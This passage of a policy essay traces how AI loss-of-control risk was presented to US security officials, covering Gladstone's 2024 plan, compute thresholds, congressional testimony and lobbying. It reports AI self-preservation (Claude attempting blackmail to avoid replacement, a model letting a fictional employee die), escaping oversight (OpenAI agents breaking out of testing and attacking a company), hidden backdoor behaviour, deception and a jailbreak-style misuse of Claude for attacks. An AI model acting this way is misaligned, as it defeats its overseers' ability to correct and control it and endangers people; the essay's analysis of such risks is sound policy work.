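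The second is preparedness, which includes working groups across agencies, training for officials, plans for specific emergencies and "indications and warnings," the intelligence practice of listing observable signs of a coming threat and watching for them. These measures are useful even if the chance of losing control is small, since they would also help with cyberattacks and accidents. Gladstone, a firm that briefed officials, had a commercial interest in the training.

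Under the third proposal, the government would fund AI safety research, including alignment methods that would still work on AGI, and develop safety and security standards. This follows from Gladstone's diagnosis. If nobody knows how to align a powerful system and companies have too little reason to find out, public money could help.

The fourth proposal, the most ambitious domestic one, is for Congress to create a Frontier AI Systems Administration to write rules and issue licenses for the most capable models. According to TIME, developers would need permission to train and deploy models above one level of computing power, and training above a higher level would be illegal. The agency could raise the limit as evidence of safety accumulated, or lower it if existing models proved dangerous. Authorities would also urgently consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, the learned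 numbers that let anyone who has them run and alter a model, possibly with jail time for violators. The proposal also includes civil and criminal liability for damage, and emergency powers for the government to respond to fast-moving incidents.

The fifth would put similar safeguards into international law. An International AI Agency would check that countries complied, and allies would jointly control the supply chain. Mowshowitz noticed that the plan did not explain why China would agree to this or what would happen if it refused. That is a serious omission in a plan for a security audience, because American officials are unlikely to accept strict limits at home if they expect China to ignore them.

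The plan's limit on training also fits awkwardly with the background study, which rates training as the least risky stage of an AI system's life and continuous learning, where a deployed system keeps changing, as the most risky. The study rates testing and internal use as moderate risks, yet OpenAI's agents escaped during testing. For models above the limit, stopping training does prevent the later stages, and regulators can detect a huge training run more easily than careless testing. But for models below the limit, much would depend on the plan's lesser-known rules for testing and deployment.

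### The breakout timeline

Harris and colleagues decide how strict the limits should be using an "AI breakout timeline," the time an actor would need to match the current best system by training one from scratch. It resembles nuclear breakout time, how long a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb. Their example rules aim for a breakout timeline of 18 months for a model equivalent to GPT-4, under worst-case assumptions. Regulators would choose their own target based on how much warning emergency planners needed.

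As a rough illustration, suppose that training a GPT-4-scale model takes about 2×10^25 operations (basic arithmetic steps). This and the other figures here are not Gladstone's. Finishing in 18 months, or about 4.7×10^7 seconds, would take about 4×10^17 operations per second. If each chip sustains 4×10^14 operations per second, that requires roughly 1,000 chips. To keep the breakout timeline at 18 months or more, the government would have to stop unlicensed actors from assembling more than about 1,000 such chips.

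If better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with one-sixth of the computation, the same 1,000 chips would finish in three months. Regulators would have to lower the limit to about 175 chips to restore the 18-month delay. Another sixfold improvement would cut the time for the original 1,000 chips to about two weeks, and regulators would have to lower the limit to about 30 chips to keep the delay.

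Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold every year. At that rate, an actor with 1,000 chips could wait a year for better algorithms, train for three months and finish in 15 months instead of the original 18. Real actors would also need data, skilled staff and access to the new methods, which would slow many of them down. But the calculation suggests that a fixed limit on chips or computation would become much less effective within a year or two.

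Gladstone saw this problem, warning in a passage TIME quotes that better algorithms could make it "impractical to mitigate advanced AI proliferation through compute concentrations at all." The report suggested that the new agency could explore blocking the publication of research that improves efficiency, but conceded that this might harm American industry and prove unworkable.

### The dispute over thresholds

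A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a legal rule applies to a model. Mowshowitz read the report as setting increasingly strict tiers that began at 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 operations, with the top tier for models too dangerous to build for now. On that reading, GPT-4, which was already on sale and had used an estimated 2×10^25 operations, would have fallen in the forbidden tier. TIME described the report's example threshold differently, as a ban starting just above the level of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini.

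Mowshowitz liked the basic structure, in which developers need permission above one threshold and may not train at all above another. He objected that the thresholds were far too low and would badly damage American competitiveness. He thought strict licensing would in practice have to start at about 10^26 operations, the level at which the Biden administration already required companies to report. In his view, a ban could not realistically start below 10^27, and 10^28 was more likely.

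Edouard Harris replied that none of the numbers were recommendations. They showed how a regulator could calculate consistent thresholds, and the report stated this in several places. AI was changing so quickly that any specific figure might be out of date by the time officials finished reading the report. His brother had made a similar point in VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines*, describing the plan as a combination of "robust frameworks with flexible components."

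Mowshowitz accepted the correction but thought the warning should appear everywhere a reader might see the numbers in isolation, and that people would treat them as proposals anyway. Harris had described the report's recommendations correctly, but Mowshowitz's prediction was also right, because an official who sees a table of thresholds in a government-commissioned plan will assume the contractor considers them sensible.

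Newer evidence makes the low thresholds look better than they did in 2024. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms had contributed the most to recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most capable models in the world, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Mowshowitz's licensing threshold would have missed all of those. Gladstone's example thresholds would probably have caught more of them, but also many older and weaker models that had turned out to be harmless.

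Kaplan added that public estimates of how much computation Anthropic used had typically been too high. A regulator relying on them could therefore have thought a model was above a threshold when it was below. A rule based on a compute threshold needs companies to disclose their figures and some way to check them. It also needs a direct test of what a model can do, because such a test can catch an efficient model that the threshold would miss. Gladstone's example rules included one. A model could enter a stricter tier by scoring at least 70 percent on a well-known multiple-choice exam, whatever its training compute, though that exam is a crude measure of danger.

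Kaplan's statement is less damaging to Gladstone's proposals on chips. He still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to run the experiments that produce better algorithms. Restricting chips could therefore slow a rival's progress even if no single training run were especially large. The evidence counts mainly against using the size of a training run to decide which models are dangerous.

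### Political and practical objections

Greg Allen, who directed an AI center at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt the training ban without "some kind of exogenous shock." American policy at the time used compute thresholds to require more transparency and monitoring, not to make training illegal.

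Mowshowitz replied that a year or two earlier, an expert would probably have called a reporting threshold very unlikely, and then ChatGPT changed the politics. He expected more shocks. Allen has been right about the ban so far, as the United States has not enacted it. But he was predicting whether politicians would accept the proposal, not whether it would reduce the risk.

Allen's other objection was more practical. He sympathized with the worry that open-source AI makes the risks harder to manage, but American law has limited reach, and he asked whether banning the release of powerful models would simply drive the open-source community to Europe. The plan's international agreements are meant to prevent this, but they would take years to negotiate, and developers could move much sooner.

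Edouard Harris said that Gladstone had spent a lot of time looking for an alternative, because he considered open source "overall massively positive for the world." The firm was persuaded because users can cheaply remove a model's safety features once they have its weights, and nobody can recall weights after their release. This is a strong reason to test a model carefully before releasing it, but a weaker reason for one country to ban such releases alone, since a model released in Paris would be just as impossible to recall and just as easy to download in Ohio.

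## What have former officials told Congress?

On June 25, 2025, fifteen months after Gladstone published its plan, Mark Beall warned the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party about losing control of AI. By then he was speaking for the AI Policy Network. The committee investigates competition with China and holds hearings, but it cannot advance bills. The committee's transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), lists sixteen members present at the session, which lasted an hour and forty minutes.

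The chairman, John Moolenaar, opened the hearing by comparing AI to the space race and declaring "a new Cold War." He wanted to hear how to stop chip smuggling and keep American technology from reaching China. Beall testified alongside Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Thomas Mahnken, a former Pentagon policy planner who runs the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defense think tank. Before Beall testified, Moolenaar told members that he had helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and co-founded Gladstone.

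### Beall's two races

Beall told the committee that the United States was in two races. One was with China, for economic, military and geopolitical advantage, and he thought everyone in the room understood it. He described the other, toward superintelligence, as "humanity against time." He said prize-winning scientists were warning about very advanced systems "that human beings may lose control of."

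This distinction lets a member of Congress be tough on China and worried about AI at the same time. In the race with China, one country's gain is largely the other's loss, but a superintelligence that escaped its makers' control would be a disaster for both, no matter where it was built.

Beall grouped his recommendations under the words "protect, promote, and prepare." To protect American technology, he wanted tighter controls on chips, citing two think tanks' estimate that smugglers had taken about 100,000 advanced AI chips, worth some $2 billion, into China the previous year. To promote it, he wanted deregulation, exports to allies, faster adoption by soldiers and intelligence officers, and a military "twice as lethal at half the cost."

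Only his advice on preparing dealt with loss of control. He asked Congress to set up a classified program to measure "loss of control risk and weaponization risk," so lawmakers would have data to act on. If uncontrollable systems seemed imminent, he also wanted a narrow dialogue with China about reducing the danger, provided the two sides could find a way to verify any agreement.

These requests were modest compared with the Gladstone plan he had co-written, and they did not include a licensing agency or any limit on training. A testing program would not restrict anyone by itself, and a dialogue that starts only when the danger is close may start too late to produce an agreement.

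Beall (2025) was blunter in his written statement. He wrote that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived," compared the situation to the Cuban missile crisis, and suggested that the two countries might need a treaty. He also wrote "existential crisis" where he later said only "crisis." But the written statement omits the phrase "loss of control" and the testing program, so staff who read only that version would have learned that superintelligence could be catastrophic, but not what Beall wanted Congress to do about American systems.

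Both versions also blur the distinction between loss of control and weaponization. Beall said that "in the wrong hands and without guardrails," superintelligence could destroy electric grids, develop incurable viruses and empty bank accounts. Those examples would alarm a security committee, but most would also fit a warning about hostile governments or criminals.

The biggest difficulty with Beall's argument is that the same American companies are competing with China and racing to build superintelligence, with the same chips and largely the same models. Building data centers faster helps the United States compete with China but also brings superintelligence closer. Beall came closest to addressing this when Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, asked whether differing state laws would slow the country down. Beall said that the two countries' relative speed is what matters, so the United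 States could keep its lead by slowing China. That would give American companies time for safety work if they chose to use it that way. But he also told LaHood that "we can still accelerate," and he did not explain what would make the companies use their lead to proceed more cautiously.

He did tell LaHood that he favored federal guardrails and a federal override of state laws. His example was nuclear energy, where he thought lax early rules had contributed to an accident. The accident, he said, led to regulation so strict that the country lost much of the industry. The argument suited a committee that feared overregulation, but he did not say what the guardrails would be.

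### Which members took up loss of control

Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, raised the subject before any witness spoke. He played a clip from *The Matrix* and described it as the last humans fighting an AI army that had escaped human control. He said no AI, American or Chinese, should go on the market until "we know it is safe," and that he was working on a bill to require AGI to be aligned with human values.

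Fourteen members asked questions, and four, two from each party, asked about AI acting outside human control. Two of the four, Krishnamoorthi and Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked Clark rather than Beall. Clark had described a test in which Anthropic's model Claude worked as an assistant at a fictional company. Claude read emails implying that the company would soon replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some runs, it tried to blackmail the executive. Krishnamoorthi asked about a separate experiment in which a model let a fictional employee die to avoid being replaced. Clark confirmed this but stressed that the circumstances were extreme.

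Dunn asked whether he should worry about his own computer and banking data being used against him. Clark said no, because American companies do this research and publish it, but he added that the severe risks could come from Chinese models, which nobody was watching as closely. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could behave well for six months and then change. Clark said researchers can hide such behavior in a model, and one of Anthropic's teams would need about a month to test for it. Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt "a lot better."

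Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, came closest to Beall's concern. He understood that AI would soon conduct its own research and effectively write its own rules, sometimes in ways that people could not control. He asked what red line the United States could not allow China to cross. Beall answered that developers grow AI systems rather than build them, and cannot open them up to see how they work. He said the danger starts when an AGI-level system can take control of its own destiny and "build its successors," and that the government should be testing systems before then. This answer applied as much to American systems as to Chinese ones. Moran "absolutely" agreed, and repeated that the country had to win the race.

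Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether China, Russia or even the United States could lose control of an AI system that then became an independent actor, which every country would have to deal with. She had run out of time, so she requested written answers. She also said Beall's testimony had made clear that superintelligence was an existential threat. He had not used the word "existential" aloud, so she or her staff had probably read his written statement.

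Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted something like a Geneva Convention for AI, but he was thinking mainly of what America's adversaries might do with AI in war. When Moulton asked for first steps, Beall listed superintelligence third, after AI's effect on the nuclear balance and after the spread of autonomous weapons. Mahnken thought any such agreement was still very far off.

Questions from Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, suggest how easily a warning about loss of control can become a reason to hurry. Johnson suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many" members. He then credited Beall with saying that losing the race could trigger a global crisis, and concluded, "We have got to win." Beall had actually said that a crisis could follow if any nation developed superintelligence, "particularly a hostile Nation like the PRC." That last phrase made the misreading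 easy, and Beall answered Johnson's question about overseas data centers without correcting him. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, spoke of superintelligence as the prize, predicting that the first country to reach it would probably be the superpower of the century.

Most of the other questions were about China or jobs. Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, asked about cyberattacks, and André Carson, an Indiana Democrat, asked about information warfare. Ashley Hinson, also an Iowa Republican, asked Clark how Anthropic handled possible conflicts of interest, given its staff's ties to Open Philanthropy and the Biden administration. She asked Beall only about espionage and leaked models, perhaps because his background spared him some suspicion. Shontel Brown and Ro Khanna, both Democrats, asked about jobs. Beall told Khanna that he feared people would become "not just unemployed" but "unemployable,"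 and that he did not believe the industry's promises of a digital utopia.

Members listened to Beall respectfully, but the transcript gives little reason to think that his Pentagon record changed anyone's mind about loss of control. Krishnamoorthi had formed his view before the hearing. He and Dunn were worried by how models had behaved in an AI company's laboratory experiments.

Accounts of the hearing varied by audience. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who thought the hearing had revealed three connected challenges, including the risk that any nation developing superintelligence could lose control of it. Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* quoted Beall as saying that the country had lost its nuclear energy because of regulation.

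### Similar backgrounds, different warnings

A security career does not seem to reliably lead people to worry about loss of control. Mahnken, who sat next to Beall, did not raise it. In his statement, *Testimony Before Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party* (Mahnken, 2025), he described two ways to fail: slowing down out of fear and letting China steal American innovations. He answered "Absolutely" when Johnson asked whether too much emphasis on safety could slow the country down.

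Mahnken came closest to warning about loss of control when he worried that Chinese commanders would let algorithms make their decisions and might start a war because they trusted AI too much. This could count as loss of control only if the term includes handing decisions over to AI, as some writers use it. His real concern was human misjudgment in Beijing.

Tarun Chhabra, a former White House official, testified to a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee in December 2025 as Anthropic's head of national security. His statement was titled *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025). In April 2026, Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, gave the House select committee a statement titled *China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge* (Alperovitch, 2026). He is the least clear example of a former official here, because he is better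 known for co-founding the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike than for government service. David Feith, a former deputy assistant secretary of state and senior director at the National Security Council, gave the Senate Banking Committee a statement titled *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026) in June 2026.

The table compares their prepared statements with Beall's. The sample is five hand-picked people who all spoke at hearings about competition with China or American dominance, so it cannot show how common the warning is among former officials.

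| Witness | Does loss of control appear? | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Beall, June 2025 | Yes, in about 80 words across three spoken sentences; the phrase is absent from his written version | Classified testing, a narrow dialogue with China, chip controls, faster adoption |
| Mahnken, June 2025 | No | Faster adoption, protection of American data |
| Chhabra, December 2025 | No; three words on misalignment, all about Chinese models and developers | Controls on chips, chipmaking tools and remote access; voluntary safety standards |
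| Alperovitch, April 2026 | No | Controls on chips and chipmaking tools, action against smuggling and the copying of models |
| Feith, June 2026 | No | Six bills, mostly on export controls; closer oversight of the Commerce Department |

Even this small sample shows that a security background does not determine what a former official tells Congress. All five wanted to keep advanced American technology from China, but only Beall told Congress that people might lose control of it.

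Clark and Chhabra spoke for the same company, six months apart, but emphasized different dangers. Clark, who came from the technology industry, told the House committee that AI systems can do things their creators never intended, and described his own company's model attempting blackmail. Chhabra, the former White House official, mentioned misalignment only as something that Chinese laboratories fail to test for or report. His main example was of weaponization: a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated Claude into attacking about 30 organizations, with the AI doing 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. He used it to support his request for stricter controls on China.

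Alperovitch and Beall both expected AI to begin improving itself, but they disagreed about the consequences. Beall called that point the red line where the danger starts. Alperovitch said the first country to reach it would gain "a compounding advantage that may never be closed." If Alperovitch is right, the United States should hurry toward self-improving AI, but Beall's warning suggests it should at least have tests ready first. Alperovitch's argument also assumes that the winning country would stay in control of a system that keeps redesigning itself, which Beall doubted.

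Anthropic had recently limited access to its Mythos model because of its hacking abilities, and Feith called it "a warning of how powerful AI-enabled cyber capabilities may become." He expected similar moments in biology. This was an obvious opportunity to discuss loss of control, but he used the warning to argue that China should not get such capabilities, and said that export controls were compatible with light regulation at home.

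Witnesses may believe in a risk and still not mention it, because they get only a few minutes to speak and committees usually invite them to discuss a particular question. Chip smuggling also suits a hearing better than loss of control does, because witnesses can cite figures and endorse bills. Feith could cite estimates that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips through 2025. A witness who wanted to discuss loss of control had mostly laboratory experiments to cite, since all five witnesses testified before the public learned about OpenAI's runaway agents in the summer of 2026.

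### More voices in 2026

On April 16, 2026, the day of Alperovitch's testimony, Beall joined a less formal roundtable held by a House Oversight subcommittee. Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news account on his website, describes lawmakers raising the danger themselves. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether anyone on the panel thought the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction." Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us," but wanted serious federal funding for safety research.

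The account mentions Beall, a former Pentagon official, only once, for his warning that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress did not act on national security concerns. He may have said much more that the reporter left out. A combat veteran in Congress asked the question about destruction at this meeting.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish security think tank, published arguments about both competition with China and loss of control of AI in 2026. In January, an FDD witness testified before the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The testimony, *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (FDD, 2026), promised to correct myths that were leading policymakers toward defeat by China. In August, after the OpenAI breakout, FDD published an op-ed, *When It Comes to AI, Why Is 'Out of Control' the Goal?* (Siskind, 2026), which suggested that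 stronger federal oversight could help as companies warn that their models might escape human control. The op-ed brought the subject to readers who were used to hearing about China, though it was not testimony and does not commit FDD to a position.

### Brad Carson's appeal

Brad Carson, a former Under Secretary of the Army who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, appealed to Congress in Fortune on September 17, 2026. He had much stronger evidence than Beall had in 2025. OpenAI's runaway agents had attacked a real company, a researcher had just resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had both said the industry should slow down.

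Carson argued that the most dangerous models are the ones companies are still training and testing, which the public never sees. All of his requests therefore concern what happens inside the companies. He wanted a reporting duty like those of airlines and banks that would also require companies to preserve their logs and the traces of what their AI agents did. Otherwise, a company could reset its systems and leave investigators with nothing to examine.

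He also wanted independent auditors to have guaranteed, continuing access and to work alongside government examiners. The outside research groups METR and Redwood Research had reviewed the OpenAI incident, but OpenAI decided when they could work and what they could look at. Days before Carson's appeal, the two chief executives agreed to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Carson welcomed this but questioned whether oversight should depend on voluntary promises, which a company under commercial pressure could presumably withdraw.

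He also asked for binding standards for high-risk internal tests and more openness about how companies use AI to develop AI. He noted that OpenAI had been using AI in its own research in a way that may have made it lax about supervising the agents. This practice is uncomfortably close to Beall's red line, although using AI as a research assistant falls well short of letting it build its own successor.

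Carson's proposals fit the OpenAI incident better than Beall's or Gladstone's main ones. A limit on the size of training runs would not have made OpenAI watch its tests more carefully. Beall's classified program might have measured the agents' abilities, but it would not have required the company to tell anyone that they had escaped. But reporting rules and audits mostly help people learn from an incident afterward. They would do less against a first failure too severe to recover from, which was Gladstone's central fear.

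He made little use of his national security background. Fortune's byline gave only his position at Americans for Responsible Innovation, and the article did not mention his time at the Pentagon or the competition with China. He relied on the authority of researchers and chief executives in the industry, and wrote that their warnings made it harder to argue that regulation could wait. He also said the episode was "not a reason to panic."

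Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month.

### What the AI Policy Network lobbied for

Beall's organization also lobbied Congress between hearings. The subjects included testing of advanced systems, the readiness of security agencies, liability, and nonproliferation rules to stop dangerous AI capabilities from spreading, according to the lobbying tracker Legis1. According to Congress.wiki, the organization hired the firm Skyline Capitol and reported $130,000 across four filings. By comparison, spending on all AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026).

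A *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the first quarter of that year gives more detail. It is almost certainly the network's, since it uses the same wording about "uncontrolled superintelligence" and names the same Skyline Capitol lobbyists. The phrase appears under defense, science and even trade, where it is followed by a list of bills on chip exports.

Six of the fourteen bills in the filing concern export controls, including the Chip Security Act, which Beall had supported at the 2025 hearing. Others are closer to loss of control, including the AI Risk Evaluation Act, the Hawley and Blumenthal bill with the broad definition of the term, and a bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies. The lobbyists also raised the monitoring of foreign AGI development, federal money for research on aligning and controlling AI, and a permanent legal basis and budget for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation,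 the government's AI testing office. Lobbyists do not have to state a position on each bill in a disclosure filing, so the list shows what the network discussed, not necessarily what it supported.

The requests for research money and a testing office follow most directly from a fear of losing control of AI. Beall had not named either in his opening statement nine months earlier. The export bills had more obvious appeal to members worried about China, but they would help with loss of control only if American developers used a bigger lead to take more care.

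The six lobbyists named in the filing had all worked in Congress, for members of both parties. The best known was Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah who had served on the House Intelligence Committee. Beall, a Pentagon veteran, was not among them. The network seems to have used him as a public witness and relied on people with congressional experience for much of its private lobbying.

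## How was the risk reworded for a security audience?

In February 2024, Gladstone told the State Department that American companies were racing one another to build AI they might not be able to control. Fourteen months later, the firm's founders published a report on how the United States could build superintelligence before China. They still warned about loss of control, but listed it third of four problems, after Chinese parts in American data centers and Chinese spies in American AI companies.

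Jeremie and Edouard Harris worked on both the earlier plan and *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), so comparing the two shows how they changed their presentation. Others worded the risk differently. In April 2024, four senators proposed rules to stop people from using frontier AI to cause mass harm. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treated loss of control as one reason for countries to threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, borrowed a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for enemy attacks.

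| Authors and date | What causes the harm? | Who is the adversary? | Main remedy | Where does loss of control stand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris and colleagues, February 2024 | AI companies that compete at the expense of safety | Thieves and attackers, and possibly the AI itself | Limits on development, a licensing agency, international law | Level with weaponization |
| Four senators, April 2024 | People who misuse advanced AI | Foreign adversaries, terrorists and other "bad actors" | Safeguards, and a license before release | Absent |
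| Hendrycks and colleagues, March 2025 | Countries seeking dominance, terrorists, uncontrolled AI | Rival states, terrorists and AI systems | Threats of sabotage, nonproliferation, competitiveness | Third of three threats, and a reason for deterrence |
| Harris and Harris, April 2025 | Poor security, Chinese espionage and sabotage | The Chinese Communist Party | Secure American AI, delay China's, then build superintelligence | Third of four challenges |
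| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, February 2026 | AI systems that depart from their operators' limits | The AI's own behavior | Seven indicators and a scale of warning levels | The whole subject |

The senators left out loss of control, the two 2025 documents ranked it below other threats, and the 2026 paper dealt only with it, so the risk did not steadily become less prominent as the audience changed. Because these authors had different purposes, only the two Gladstone documents are direct evidence of anyone rewording their own warning.

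### Weapons of mass destruction as a model

In 2024, Harris and colleagues called the risks "WMD-enabling" and "WMD-like," after weapons of mass destruction. "WMD-enabling" suits an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon. "WMD-like" is broad enough to cover an AI that causes a catastrophe by itself, so they could raise loss of control with nonproliferation officials in language those officials already used.

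The comparison did not require a foreign enemy, and the plan's executive summary never mentions China. Harris and colleagues aimed most of their proposed limits at AI companies. They also worried about competition between countries, which they wanted to prevent because it risked "triggering an AGI arms race."

Five weeks after Gladstone published the plan, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed their own framework, which kept the part about weapons. In their letter, published in *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Office of Senator Angus King, 2024), they asked for safeguards against four "extreme risks": biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear. In each case, they had in mind a person or government misusing AI.

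Under the proposal archived in AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), developers would notify a federal oversight body before training a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, and would need a license to release it. The license evaluation would consider only the four listed risks. A model that resisted shutdown could therefore pass if it had adequate safeguards against helping people with weapons or cyberattacks.

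A regulator might have read the cyber category broadly enough to cover an AI that attacked a computer network on its own. The oversight body would also have studied new risks and reported them to Congress, so loss of control could have been added to the rules later. But the senators did not ask for it to be included, and even a broad reading of the license rule would not have covered OpenAI's agents, which escaped during testing.

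MIRI's *Romney Framework comments* (2024) pointed out the omission to Romney's office a month later. MIRI praised the proposal as a first step and asked the senators to add tests for what it called model autonomy, meaning harmful behavior that comes from the AI itself, even when its user means well. It wanted these tests to begin during training, since a model could be dangerous before its release.

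The senators may have left out loss of control because misuse was much easier to document. Their letter cites the Pentagon, the State Department, the director of the FBI and a national laboratory on the danger of people using AI for attacks. They would have had trouble finding similar official sources on AI escaping human control. They may also have kept the proposal narrow to attract colleagues, since they presented the framework as the start of a discussion.

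### Loss of control as a reason for deterrence

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made loss of control part of a theory about how great powers behave. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

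*Superintelligence Strategy* begins its argument with a country that rushes to build superintelligence. If the country loses control of the system, every other country is in danger. If it keeps control, it may gain enough power to dominate its rivals. Either way, the rivals have a reason to stop the project, and they probably can, because large data centers are hard to hide and easy to damage. A government that understands this should expect sabotage and hold back. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

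An official can accept this argument without deciding how likely loss of control is, because fear of a rival's success leads to the same policy. This makes MAIM persuasive to skeptics, but it also means a government could adopt the policy and do nothing to make its own AI safer.

Hendrycks and colleagues explain why they think a rushed project would fail. In their example, a developer runs 10,000 copies of an AI that can do world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year, leaving people little time to notice and fix mistakes. If a developer let this process run at full speed, they write, losing control would be "highly likely and the default."

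They expect competition to make governments accept that gamble, and warn that officials who fear defeat by a rival might tolerate a greater than ten percent chance of losing control of AI. They want governments to stay close to the limit the physicist Arthur Compton set before the first atomic test, which was a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere.

MAIM would slow AI down, unlike most proposals for beating China. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is broadly sympathetic to deterrence, warns that if AI projects became well defended against hacking and other sabotage, a rival could carry out its threat only with missiles. Even before then, sabotage could escalate into a military conflict. The paper also finds it implausible that deterrence could stop AI progress permanently.

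Deterrence does little against gradual loss of control. Like Mowshowitz, Hendrycks and colleagues worry about companies that hand their decisions to AI. They add that armies cannot risk falling behind either, and that people eventually lose the skills to take over again. People lose control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions." A foreign government can disable a training run, but it has no comparable target when thousands of firms are buying software that works.

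### America's Superintelligence Project

In late 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. Harris and Harris spent a year examining how a national superintelligence project might work and could fail. They interviewed more than a hundred specialists, including special forces operators, intelligence officers, lawyers, data center builders and staff at the leading AI companies.

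Security takes up most of the report. The Harris brothers toured a data center with former special forces operators, one of whom estimated that an attack costing about $20,000 could destroy a key component. The site's security chief thought repairs to the $2 billion facility would take at least six months. The brothers do not reveal the method, but they say a cheap fix exists. They also found that American data centers rely on Chinese suppliers for many parts, which China could withhold or tamper with.

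Their most striking claim is that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American AI companies. They support it with public cases, including that of a Google engineer who stole trade secrets, and with the judgment of anonymous former officials. The public cases show that China spies on the industry, but readers have to trust the anonymous officials for the claim about every company.

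If the claim is true, faster American research also helps China. The brothers write that until the companies are secure, "there is no lead for us to lose." American agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies, so Beijing might even learn about a breakthrough before Washington does.

They propose intensive vetting and monitoring of staff, because China pressures researchers through their relatives and property there. They acknowledge that Chinese researchers have been invaluable to American AI. Such measures could still penalize people for where their families live. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that trying to make AI companies proof against a superpower's spies would be self-defeating, because it would take years and drive away talented researchers whom American companies need.

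The section on controlling AI is a serious warning, though it fills only seven of the report's 62 pages, compared with 26 on the security of data centers and AI developers. The brothers describe models that got out of restricted test environments or deceived people. They also asked 12 current and former researchers at leading AI companies about the chance of losing control of a superintelligence once someone builds it. Typical answers ranged from 10 to 80 percent, and researchers with a financial stake in the companies gave similar answers to those without one. Twelve people are too few to represent the field, but even 10 percent is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit.

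The reason for wanting to control AI has changed. In the 2024 plan, the catastrophe was an AI escaping its makers. In 2025, Harris and Harris open their discussion of control by saying that the project must develop AI-powered "denial capabilities," apparently tools for holding rivals back, though they redact the details. They explain that such a tool would be useless if it behaved unpredictably. That is true, but it makes loss of control sound like a defect in a weapon, and readers learn only later in the section that researchers fear something much worse.

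The brothers recommend substantial safeguards against loss of control. Separate leaders for strategy, security and control would have to approve major decisions. A technical expert would report directly to the head of the project on the risk of losing control. The project would protect whistleblowers and be able to stop if the danger became too great. It would also reserve money and computing power for control research, which the government would fund because the brothers think investors have too little reason to.

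Their fourth challenge is oversight of the people in charge. A controlled superintelligence could give a few officials or executives enormous power, so Harris and Harris want checks modeled on those for nuclear weapons. The Energy Department would probably supervise the project, but private companies would do most of the work, and investors would share the profits from any products that were safe to sell.

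Under the strategy, the United States would delay China's progress, secure American AI research, and only then push ahead toward a controlled superintelligence. The effort to delay China would include offensive operations from the beginning. Harris and Harris admit that this could cause escalation and that China would soon discover the project and respond, but they think an American company close to superintelligence would provoke an attack anyway.

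They stop short of saying that the government should launch the project, and they stress that many of their recommendations would make sense without it. But they also say that the country should have started building secure facilities "yesterday," and that the race to superintelligence, which in 2024 they had wanted to prevent, "is already on."

Hendrycks and colleagues had published their case against a superintelligence Manhattan Project a month earlier. They argued that China would see the project as a bid for dominance and would act before it succeeded. Harris and Harris credit Hendrycks for some of their points about sabotage, so the two groups expected similar behavior from China, but they disagreed about whether the United States could stay ahead despite that behavior.

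### Watching AI as if it were an adversary

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues adapted indications and warning, a practice that American intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War. Analysts list in advance the signs to watch for, such as troop movements, which are called indicators. When someone observes an indicator, it becomes an indication, and enough indications can trigger a planned response. Steven Kelly, one of the co-authors, is a retired FBI agent who served on the National Security Council staff.

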